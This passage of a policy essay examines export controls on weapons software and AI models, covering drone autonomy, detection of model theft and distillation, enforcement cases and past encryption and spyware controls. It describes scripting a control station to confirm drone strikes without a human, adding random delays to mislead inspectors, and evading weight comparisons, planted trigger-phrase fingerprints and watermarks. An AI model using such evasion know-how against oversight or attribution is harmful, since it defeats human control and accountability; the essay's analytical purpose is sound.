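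Spare parts matter even more. Trevithick expects jailbroken jets would soon be grounded, because the United States could stop supplying parts. The Aviationist describes a slower decline, in which a disconnected F-35 still flies but becomes less able to survive modern defences. Both reject the rumour that Washington has a remote "kill switch". Tuinman told parliament in 2025 that the United States could limit the use of Dutch weapons only by blocking parts.

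The Dutch government did not settle whether a jailbreak was possible. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, Tuinman's successor, Boswijk (2026), was asked this and whether the contracts allowed it. He replied only that the remark concerned a very unlikely and undesirable situation and that Tuinman had not advocated breaking the agreements. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026) records that Boswijk also refused to speculate about what the country would lose if the Americans stopped supplying parts.

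The United States has leverage over foreign F-35 owners largely because they keep needing spare parts and updates. A single-use explosive drone needs no spare parts, and an army that has bought 5,000 of them may never ask the maker for an update. The seller of such weapons therefore has to rely much more on the locks it installed before delivery.

### Removing the human decision to fire

Suppose a government licenses the export of an attack drone on condition that a person approves every strike. The drone circles until its recognition software identifies a vehicle as a tank, then dives once the operator has looked at the picture and pressed a button. In simplified form, its program launches an attack if the software's confidence score is at least 90 per cent and the operator has confirmed. If the buyer deletes the confirmation requirement, the drone attacks on its own. It needs no new camera,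 recognition software or guidance system, because the licensed version already has them.

Signed software makes it difficult to delete the human confirmation step, but the buyer also has the control station and can write a short program that sends the confirmation whenever the recogniser marks a target. The drone still runs exactly the software the seller approved, with a valid signature, but no person is confirming the targets.

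The altered drone would be a worse weapon in one respect, because it would have no operator to notice if one in ten of the vehicles it marked was really a tractor. A buyer in a desperate war might accept those mistakes, or care less about them than the seller's government does.

Pentagon policy requires anti-tamper mechanisms in autonomous weapons, which should make a drone itself harder to modify. Leaving out the target-recognition software is a more reliable protection, since a person then has to find the target and steer the drone to it. But the drone may then fail when jamming cuts the video link, and buyers want autonomy largely because of jamming.

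Regulators can also assume that the buyer will make the change and decide whether to allow the export on that basis. The Department of State did something similar with large underwater vehicles. It chose the 3,000-pound limit as the smallest size at which a vehicle could carry significant weapons, and it wanted to cover research vehicles that a buyer could easily turn into weapons "post-sale". Companies objected that the limit would cover some of Kongsberg's HUGIN vehicles, which oceanographers and the oil industry use. The department agreed that some had civil uses but kept the limit.

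It then created an exemption for temporary exports of vehicles up to 8,000 pounds for certain civil work, as long as no foreign person takes over ownership, registration or control of the vehicle. An American company can, for example, take its vehicle abroad to survey a seabed and then bring it home. This is a sensible compromise because the owner keeps the vehicle, but it doesn't help a foreign institute that wants to own one.

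### What an inspector could find

An inspector visiting the buyer of the attack drones could count them, look for broken seals, and compare the installed software with the approved version. A broken seal or a mismatch in the software would be good evidence of tampering. As with a downloaded model, a match would prove much less, because the buyer could reinstall the original software for the visit. The inspector would also have to examine every control station to find a program that presses the button for the operator, and could not check the drones used in combat because they would no longer exist.

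Records of each strike could help show whether a person had confirmed the target. If the confirmation repeatedly arrived a tenth of a second after the recogniser marked a target, a program was almost certainly sending it. But a programmer could hide this by adding a random delay of a few seconds. Signing the records would stop the buyer from editing the times, but neither the signed records nor a video of the strike would show who or what sent the confirmation. Even if an operator did press the button after two seconds, nobody could tell from the records whether that person had considered the target or was approving every target the recogniser marked.

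An unannounced visit would be more useful, since the buyer would have less time to hide changes. Few governments would agree to one at a military base during a war, when the incentive to remove the human decision is strongest.

### Building the same ability from ordinary parts

A buyer may not need to alter the imported weapon's software. In Ukraine, both sides use small drones that a pilot steers by video. Jamming often breaks the connection in the last few hundred metres, so developers add a small computer to the drone. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and the computer's software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it.

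Much of the necessary software is free. YOLO, a widely used family of programs, finds and labels objects in video quickly enough to run on a small computer. A team can draw boxes around military vehicles in footage it has collected and train an existing model further on those examples. YOLO's original creator, Joseph Redmon, stopped doing computer-vision research in 2020 because of its military uses, but anyone could still download the released versions. US export rules don't cover published software of this kind, and the 2020 control on satellite-image software did not change that.

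Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Wartime figures like these are hard to check and vary with the target and the weather, but even half that improvement would explain why so many units want the technology.

The computers are ordinary commercial products. Companies can export most of them to most countries without a licence. Western governments ban their sale to Russia, but they still end up in Russian weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, used a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras.

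These systems don't replace advanced military software. A low-cost recogniser can mistake a decoy for a tank or lose a vehicle in smoke, and it can't combine radar, infrared and electronic signals as a modern fighter does. The munitions rules still protect abilities that took years of secret testing to develop, but following a visible vehicle and flying into it is no longer one of them. Even if an imported drone's software is perfectly locked, the buyer can add a small computer and a second camera and connect them to the controls in place of the pilot.

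## Detecting and punishing violations

An inspector who suspects that a buyer has diverted AI chips can visit the data centre and check the serial numbers, but this check can fail. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment over AI servers allegedly diverted to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

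A model that customers use over the internet offers even less to inspect. R Street Institute points out that such a model has no inventory and no site to visit, and that an American customer can forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

### Where an investigation stops

Suppose an American developer notices 2,000 accounts sending similar programming questions. It has their payment records, internet addresses and requests, but the government has none of this until the developer reports it or a prosecutor demands it. The addresses lead to a reseller in Singapore that keeps its customer list there, so American investigators need help from the Singaporean authorities. Months later, they get the list and find the name of a shell company. Even if they can trace that company to a laboratory in Beijing, they can't arrest the culprit, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China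 and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens.

One developer's records may also show only part of a campaign, because distillers spread their requests over several developers. Developers could combine their records, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that uncertainty about antitrust law makes them cautious about sharing information with competitors. The essay argues that narrow exchanges about attackers' methods would probably be lawful and asks regulators to confirm this, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

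Suspects sometimes travel to countries that will arrest them. In 2018, Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. She went home almost three years later after a deal with prosecutors, and in the meantime China had imprisoned two Canadians. Few governments would want to risk a similar dispute to arrest someone for using fake API accounts.

### Comparing the weights

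An investigation can also start from a suspicious foreign model. If someone has stolen the weights and retrained them, the best evidence is in the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should be almost uncorrelated when compared position by position. For a million independent weights, the correlation would typically be within about 0.001 of zero. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a retrained copy could still have a correlation above 0.9 with the original.

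A thief can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal units along with their connections. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places. Better tests match up the two models' units before comparing their weights, or measure properties that reordering doesn't change. Heavy retraining or removing whole layers weakens the match further.

Poorly designed tests can also lead to false accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The group had compared a rough summary of each layer instead of the individual weights. Huawei denied copying, and critics replied that the method also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected. Anyone who relies on such a score first needs to know how often models known to be unrelated get a similar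 one.

Investigators can't compare weights if the thief keeps the copy on a private server. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, because the student model has its own weights.

### Secret phrases and accidental fingerprints

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to give a particular odd answer to an odd phrase. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably came from the developer's weights. Partial erasure need not ruin this evidence. In a hypothetical case, the developer plants 20 such phrases, and an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each planted answer. If further training erases 15 of them, the stolen model still gives five planted answers. The chance of an unrelated model giving five or more is about one in 60 billion, assuming the matches are independent. The thief can still defeat the test by filtering out strange requests. A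 model distilled from the original's outputs is also unlikely to learn the planted answers if the distiller never sends the secret phrases.

A model can carry a fingerprint that its developers did not plan. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill they had taught their own model from unpublished scans, and that it made the same mistakes as their model. This was persuasive evidence of copying because another developer was unlikely to have taught its model the same skill without those scans. Members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

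### Watermarks and their error rates

Watermarks are more useful against distillation. In a common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves, green and red, and the developer's software nudges the model towards green. The division changes with the preceding text, so readers are unlikely to notice. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of 140 or more being green by chance is about one in 100 million.

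A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up some of the same preference. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detected this with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000, even when only 5 per cent of the training data was watermarked.

Training on other text weakens the signal. If 52 per cent of a student model's tokens are green, an investigator needs about 15,600 tokens to obtain a result five standard deviations above chance, which an unrelated model would produce about once in 3.5 million tests. If further training reduces the green share to 50.5 per cent, the investigator needs 250,000 tokens, or 16 times as many, because the excess over 50 per cent is a quarter as large. Collecting that much text is practical if the suspect model is public.

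Removal is a bigger problem than dilution. Pan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a distiller can remove an inherited watermark by rewriting the answers before training or by correcting the student's word choices afterwards. Watermarks are also weaker in code, because there is often little choice about the next token, and code is something distillers particularly want.

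*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. That would be strong evidence if he meant deliberate statistical marks with a known error rate, but much weaker if he meant characteristic phrases, because answers from American models are all over the public web and a laboratory can collect them without opening an account.

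The same problem affects self-identification, when a model gives another model's name as its own. In December 2024 a researcher asked DeepSeek's V3 which model it was, and in five of eight attempts it identified itself as ChatGPT. It could have picked this up through distillation or from web pages containing ChatGPT conversations. Developers can also easily train a model to give the right name, so the test mostly catches careless developers.

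Even a good test will produce many false accusations if investigators apply it widely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models on a website are illicit copies, and a test detects 90 per cent of copies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 copies and about 10 legitimate models, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. Investigators would do better to use the test on models they already have reason to suspect because of account records.

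### SAP's downloads from Iran

Completed cases over controlled software look very different from the Beijing example. In 2021 the German company SAP admitted to exporting software illegally. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, SAP and its partners released American-origin software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners knew were Iranian fronts. Some senior executives knew that nobody was blocking downloads from Iranian locations, but the company did not fix the problem for years. SAP's cloud businesses also gave about 2,360 users in Iran access to U.S.-based services.

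SAP reported the violations itself and cooperated for three years, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it. It gave up $5.14 million in gains. JD Supra, a legal news site, lists a further $3.29 million for BIS and $2.13 million for the Treasury. One of these payments was credited against the other, bringing the total to just over $8 million. SAP spent $27 million, more than three times that amount, on improving its controls. The Justice Department called the violations serious, but the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, classed SAP's conduct as "non-egregious".

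The Iran sanctions also cover services, so the government did not have to settle whether remote use is an export. SAP later deactivated thousands of cloud accounts in Iran and began using location checks to block connections.

### Cadence and the military university

Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software, did not report itself and paid far more. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. Since February 2015, the university had been on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The US government believed that the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

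According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the university's listing the day it happened. Staff in China kept selling to the university under the name Central South CAD Center. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use that name in English and write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals.

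The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values the exports at $45.3 million. Criminal penalties came to nearly $118 million and BIS's civil penalty to $95 million, but the agencies credited part of each against the other, so Cadence was to pay just over $140 million in total. BIS's announcement gives the number of violations as 56 and then two more, while Export Compliance Daily (2025) gives 61. Cadence's criminal fine was only modestly discounted, at 20 per cent below the statutory maximum, because the company cooperated only partially.

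### Why penalties fall on companies within reach

Both companies had a lot to lose in the United States, where they had customers and assets and needed goodwill to keep trading. Their own emails and download records also supplied much of the evidence. SAP had a further reason to confess, since the Justice Department presumes it will not prosecute a company that reports itself unless there are aggravating factors. A foreign laboratory with no American business would gain little from this offer. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, was also working for an American company when he took the files.

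The university that received Cadence's tools was already on the Entity List, and the United States could do little more to punish it. The record of fines therefore shows which violators American authorities can reach, but it is weak evidence of who commits most violations and even weaker evidence of how much copying goes undetected.

BIS also has limited capacity. In 2025 it had roughly 500 to 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered most of Southeast Asia. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the requested amount would not fully close the gap, and they blame outdated technology as well. More officers would help BIS inspect chips in Malaysia but would help less with distillation, because much of the evidence is in American companies'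 logs and the suspects are in China.

A wilful violation of the EAR carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial, and can bar a company from receiving American exports. The maximum civil penalty for each violation, as adjusted in January 2025, is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS could charge Cadence $95 million for 58 violations because the tools were expensive, whereas the flat rate would have limited the penalty to about $22 million.

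That formula works poorly for model copying. If a distiller pays $500,000 for answers that save it $50 million in development, twice the value of the transaction is only $1 million. BIS could try to count every request as a separate violation, which would raise the maximum penalty enormously, but it would first have to establish that answering those requests was an export.

### The model-theft bill

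The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate against large, state-affiliated distillation campaigns. Congress has considered a bill aimed directly at distillation, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was introduced on 15 April, and a week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill (2026).

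As introduced, the bill gives the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that have conducted "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts for them. The department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. Officials could infer a company's purpose from the pattern and volume of its requests, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. They would not need to find a fingerprint in the finished model.

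The bill defines an attack to include extraction that merely breaks a developer's terms of service, if those terms forbid using answers to train another model. The Center for Data Innovation considers this too broad because an American company could expand what conduct leads to government sanctions by rewriting its contract.

The Entity List provision would require a government committee to vote on listing companies only if they were identified for attacks that occurred after the initial assessment was finished, so the campaigns of 2026 would not by themselves require a vote. The power to freeze assets would cover earlier attacks.

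In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan proposal would have federal officials write guidance on resisting distillation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Just Security had suggested that Congress might attach the model-theft bill to the annual defence bill. The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe it as tightening limits on China's access to AI chips. Any model-theft provisions in it would still need approval from both chambers and the president.

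### Entity List proposals and China's response

The government can add a company to the Entity List without a new law or a criminal conviction. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, based in Singapore, and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. This low standard of proof suits cases where the best evidence is secret or abroad, but it makes mistakes more likely.

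The main obstacle to listing more Chinese AI companies has been political. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, cites Reuters' report that a government committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, a separate complaint from distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had listed no developer of Chinese open-weight models over distillation.

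Adding a company to the Entity List might not stop distillation. BIS listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, yet both appear in Anthropic's later accusations. A listed company can keep buying a model's answers through resellers. Listing does make it harder to buy American goods and find foreign partners, but it also burdens American companies. Just Security expects cloud providers and websites that host models to need more checks on their customers. Freezing a laboratory's assets could add to the burden by creating legal doubts for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models.

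China's Commerce Ministry responded to the threat of sanctions in July. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) quotes the ministry as accusing Washington of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, on the grounds that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. The double-standard charge does not address the allegations about fraudulent accounts. The ministry's argument that Chinese models came out at around the same time as leading American ones is also weak, because a laboratory can copy an earlier American model or add distilled data late in training.

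### The expected cost of getting caught

A simple calculation shows why large penalties may not deter a foreign laboratory. Suppose the authorities have a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation, a 0.6 chance of identifying the culprit once they detect it, and a 0.1 chance of reaching a culprit they have identified. With a penalty of $10 million, the expected cost to the violator is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $10 million = $300,000

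All the figures in this example are invented. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No change | $300,000 |
| Detection becomes certain | $600,000 |
| Identification becomes certain | $500,000 |
| Chance of reaching the culprit rises to 0.5 | $1.5 million |
| Penalty rises to $50 million | $1.5 million |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the expected cost, but the chance of reaching the culprit has the most room to rise. For a company with offices and assets in the United States, that chance might already be 0.9, which would make the expected cost $2.7 million and the same law nine times as strong a deterrent. American officials can't do much to improve their chance of arresting anyone or collecting a fine from a laboratory in Beijing. Raising the penalty is easier, but if copying is worth $5 million to the laboratory, the penalty would have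 to exceed about $167 million to deter it.

Sanctions partly avoid this problem because the government can impose them without a suspect in custody. If identification always leads to a listing, and a listing costs the laboratory $2 million in lost business, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.6 × $2 million, or $600,000, twice that of the larger fine. The threat of listing does much less to deter a company that is already listed.

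Better detection is also more valuable than the table suggests, because a developer that spots copying can block it even when no one can be punished. If blocking cuts the value of the copied answers from $5 million to $500,000, and obtaining them costs $300,000 in fees and false accounts, the original expected penalty of $300,000 is enough to make the attempt unprofitable.

Some early evidence suggests that blocking works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Zhipu had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of American developers' safeguards against distillation. The explanation comes from one anonymous source, and a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. But if the explanation is right, the safeguards helped delay a company that had already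 been on the Entity List for almost two years.

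## What happened to earlier controls on software

Governments tried to keep software from crossing borders long before AI models existed. For about fifty years the United States restricted exports of encryption. In 2013 more than 40 governments agreed to control some of the software used to break into computers. Both controls are old enough to show what happens when copies spread anyway.

### Encryption as a munition

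After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the State Department classed all of it as munitions. It kept that classification long after banks and computer companies began to need encryption too. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that munitions licences suited these companies badly because approval took weeks or months and the exporter had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through resellers often didn't know. Officials could also refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer would get a similar product elsewhere.

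In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster export approval for some products with encryption keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to try every 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own standard for sensitive unclassified data.

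The compromise suited neither companies nor the NSA. A month of secrecy was too short to protect a company's product plans. The NSA's equipment had a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording, and even weak encryption interfered with that if enough people used it. Some companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad.

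### PGP, the printed book and the Bernstein case

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls that he sent it to a couple of friends to distribute and that it was on the internet the next day, 6 June 1991. Volunteers helped him improve it, and by September 1992 a version was available in ten foreign languages.

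A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision: MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the Constitution protected the book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and put the program online, so nobody had to export an electronic copy.

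Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission before publishing his encryption method. It told him that he needed a licence to publish the method as source code, as instructions in English, or even as an academic paper. After he sued, the department said that the paper was not restricted.

In May 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled two to one in Bernstein's favour. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) held that people write source code partly for other people to read, so requiring a licence to publish it restricts speech in advance. The judges also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The rules covered source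 code on a floppy disk but not the same code printed on paper.

The court withdrew this opinion four months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules first. Rozenshtein points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

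### Why the government gave way in 2000

New rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export most widely sold encryption products after a single government review, whatever the key length. Anyone who posted free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment that protected national communication networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

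Bernstein's lawsuit was only one reason for the change. Online shopping had created a large demand for encryption, and a bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees that dealt with it. Programmers around the world were also writing open-source software together, which left no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreigners could add it. The military wanted strong encryption in the ordinary commercial products it was buying, and companies were unlikely to provide it while they couldn't sell it abroad.

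Foreign competition made the controls harder to defend. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The Clinton administration had persuaded the Wassenaar members in 1998 to control stronger mass-market encryption, but cooperation broke down after Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network. Many suspected it of spying on their companies and wanted strong encryption for protection.

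### Did the encryption controls fail?

Woodward and Rogoyski say that earlier controls on software failed because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge anyway. The Center for Data Innovation, as quoted by CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, also found little evidence that the controls had achieved their stated goals.

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls on encryption but think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Making a stronger version for Americans was expensive, and foreign customers could then see that they were getting something worse. Encryption was also hard to add to a finished product. Many companies therefore left strong encryption out, and Americans used less of it too, although no law restricted its use at home.

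Which of these two views is right depends partly on what the controls were for. They had failed by the time PGP spread abroad if the government wanted to deny strong encryption to every determined foreigner. But if it wanted most of the world's communications to stay readable, a few thousand PGP users made little difference, and each year of delay helped the NSA.

The controls' share of the delay is harder to estimate. Diffie and Landau acknowledge that encryption was technically difficult to integrate and brought little benefit until nearly everyone used it, so companies would have been slow to adopt it anyway. But the weak export versions are direct evidence that the rules changed what companies sold. The controls delayed ordinary commercial use much more than they hindered people seeking strong encryption.

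### The weaknesses that remained in 2015

The export versions outlasted the rules that had required them. A browser and a web server agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. The 1990s protocol for this included weak "export-grade" options so that American software could legally communicate with foreign software. Hardly anyone needed these options after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

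In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled a network, such as a café's wireless network, could alter a browser's opening message so that it appeared to request export-grade encryption. The server would then send a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys must be much longer than the keys described above to give the same protection. Browsers should have rejected this weak key because they had not requested it, but bugs in many of them let it through. The attacker could work out the matching secret key and then read or alter the traffic. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a server's key at about $100.

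Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to find servers that still accepted these keys.

| Servers offering encrypted web pages | Accepting export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Those with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Those at the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The US Senate's website was still listed as exposed on 10 March. By March 2016 the share of trusted servers at risk had fallen to 1.8 per cent. An attack also required a vulnerable browser and someone able to intercept the connection, so these figures overstate how many people were in danger.

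Logjam, announced two months after FREAK, exploited the export-grade form of another method, in which the browser and server use a large prime number to agree on a key. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, spent a week on calculations for one 512-bit prime and could then break any connection using that prime in about a minute. Some 82 per cent of vulnerable servers shared it, so the calculations exposed connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular sites.

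Careless programmers and server operators are partly to blame for these flaws, but the weak options existed only because of the export rules. Adrian also concludes that nobody can assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic goes everywhere. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not separate foreign users from Americans.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

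In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added hacking tools to their shared control list. Britain and France had pressed for this after reports that governments were using European spyware against dissidents. The new entries defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program run outside instructions.

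The entries covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company would need an export licence for the console that police use to control spyware, but not for the spyware on a suspect's phone.

Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a program that exploits it, then explains the method to the software's maker. If the researcher was in Texas and the maker's engineers were in India, that explanation might have needed a licence, and so might a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office. In May 2015, BIS proposed requiring licences for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard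 withdrew that year as a sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because its lawyers found Japan's version of the rules too complicated.

BIS shelved the proposal, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the software entry towards tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a further exception for many sales to private customers. The researchers had identified a drafting mistake, and correcting it was slow partly because every member had to agree.

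There is less evidence that the controls restrained the spyware trade. The strictness of a licence requirement depends on the government issuing the licences, and Italy continued to let the spyware company Hacking Team export. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including source code and records of past sales to Sudan. Criminals were using one of the leaked exploits within days. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence the following year, but the code was already public.

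Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that brokers and resellers have helped the spyware business grow despite export controls and trade bans. The controls may still have slowed that growth, but it is hard to tell because governments rarely publish the sales they refuse.

### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike, a program released in 2012, lets security specialists imitate an attack on a client's network. The specialist places a small program called a beacon on one of the client's computers. The beacon contacts a server on the internet for instructions and carries them out, performing tasks that a criminal also needs, such as stealing passwords or spreading to other machines.

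Fortra, the American company that has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets buyers before it grants a licence. This stopped many criminals from buying the software, but they could still get unlicensed copies. Customers run it on their own computers, so someone with a single leaked copy could remove the licence check and pass it on. In November 2020, what appeared to be reconstructed source code for version 4.0 turned up on GitHub with the check disabled.

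Cobalt Strike also puts a number identifying the customer's licence in each beacon. People who crack the software change or erase that number, so the same few numbers keep appearing in unrelated attacks. An investigator who sees one of these numbers can tell that the copy is probably cracked, but not who is using it.

Microsoft says that attackers used one of these cracked copies against Ireland's health service in 2021, taking over more than 80 per cent of the IT system. In the two years before Microsoft's 2023 account, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. TechTarget reports that Microsoft linked types of ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

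In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare companies share information about threats, began targeting servers that hosted unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. They had an American court order and, as Candid.Technology's *Microsoft partners with Fortra and Health-ISAC to fight Cobalt Strike abuse* notes, also made copyright claims. These claims let them ask a hosting company to remove a copy without first identifying the criminal using it.

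Police joined the effort with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency and announced in July 2024. According to ITPro, the participants reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86 per cent) were taken down. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 domain names. The average time between detecting and removing a server fell to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the improvement to automated takedown notices.

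In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. This is one of the better results reported against illicit software, but it is Fortra's own count and covers only copies that investigators could observe. It doesn't show that attacks fell by a similar amount. A ransomware gang can carry out an attack within a week, so even a copy that is soon taken down can be used in one. Some attackers had also already turned to Sliver, a free open-source alternative, so the campaign made Cobalt Strike much harder to abuse but didn't remove the ability to carry out such attacks.

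### How AI models compare

| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Cobalt Strike | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits on a floppy disk | A quick download | A terabyte or more |
| Computing power needed to run it | A personal computer | A laptop and a rented server | A cluster of AI chips |
| Who holds copies | Anyone who downloads it | Licensed customers and users of cracked copies | Closed: the developer and its hosts. Open: anyone who downloads it |
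| Dependence on updates | Low | High | Low, though newer models overtake it |
| Foreign makers | Hundreds of products | Several substitutes | Mostly Chinese developers |
| Free-speech protection in the US | Substantial for source code | Little tested | Disputed |

As with PGP, nobody can recall an open-weight model once the developer has published the file, and the exclusion for published software keeps most export rules from applying. The file's size makes little difference at that point, because a large download is only an inconvenience.

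Size matters more for closed models, because larger files take longer to steal. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill about a million floppy disks. Printing its weights, as MIT Press printed PGP's source code, would take more than 900 million pages at one character per weight and 3,000 characters per page.

A bigger difference between PGP and large AI models is how much computing power they need. People could run PGP on the computers they already had, but Kimi K3's weights need at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips just to fit in memory. Chip controls therefore still matter, though less for small models that run on home computers.

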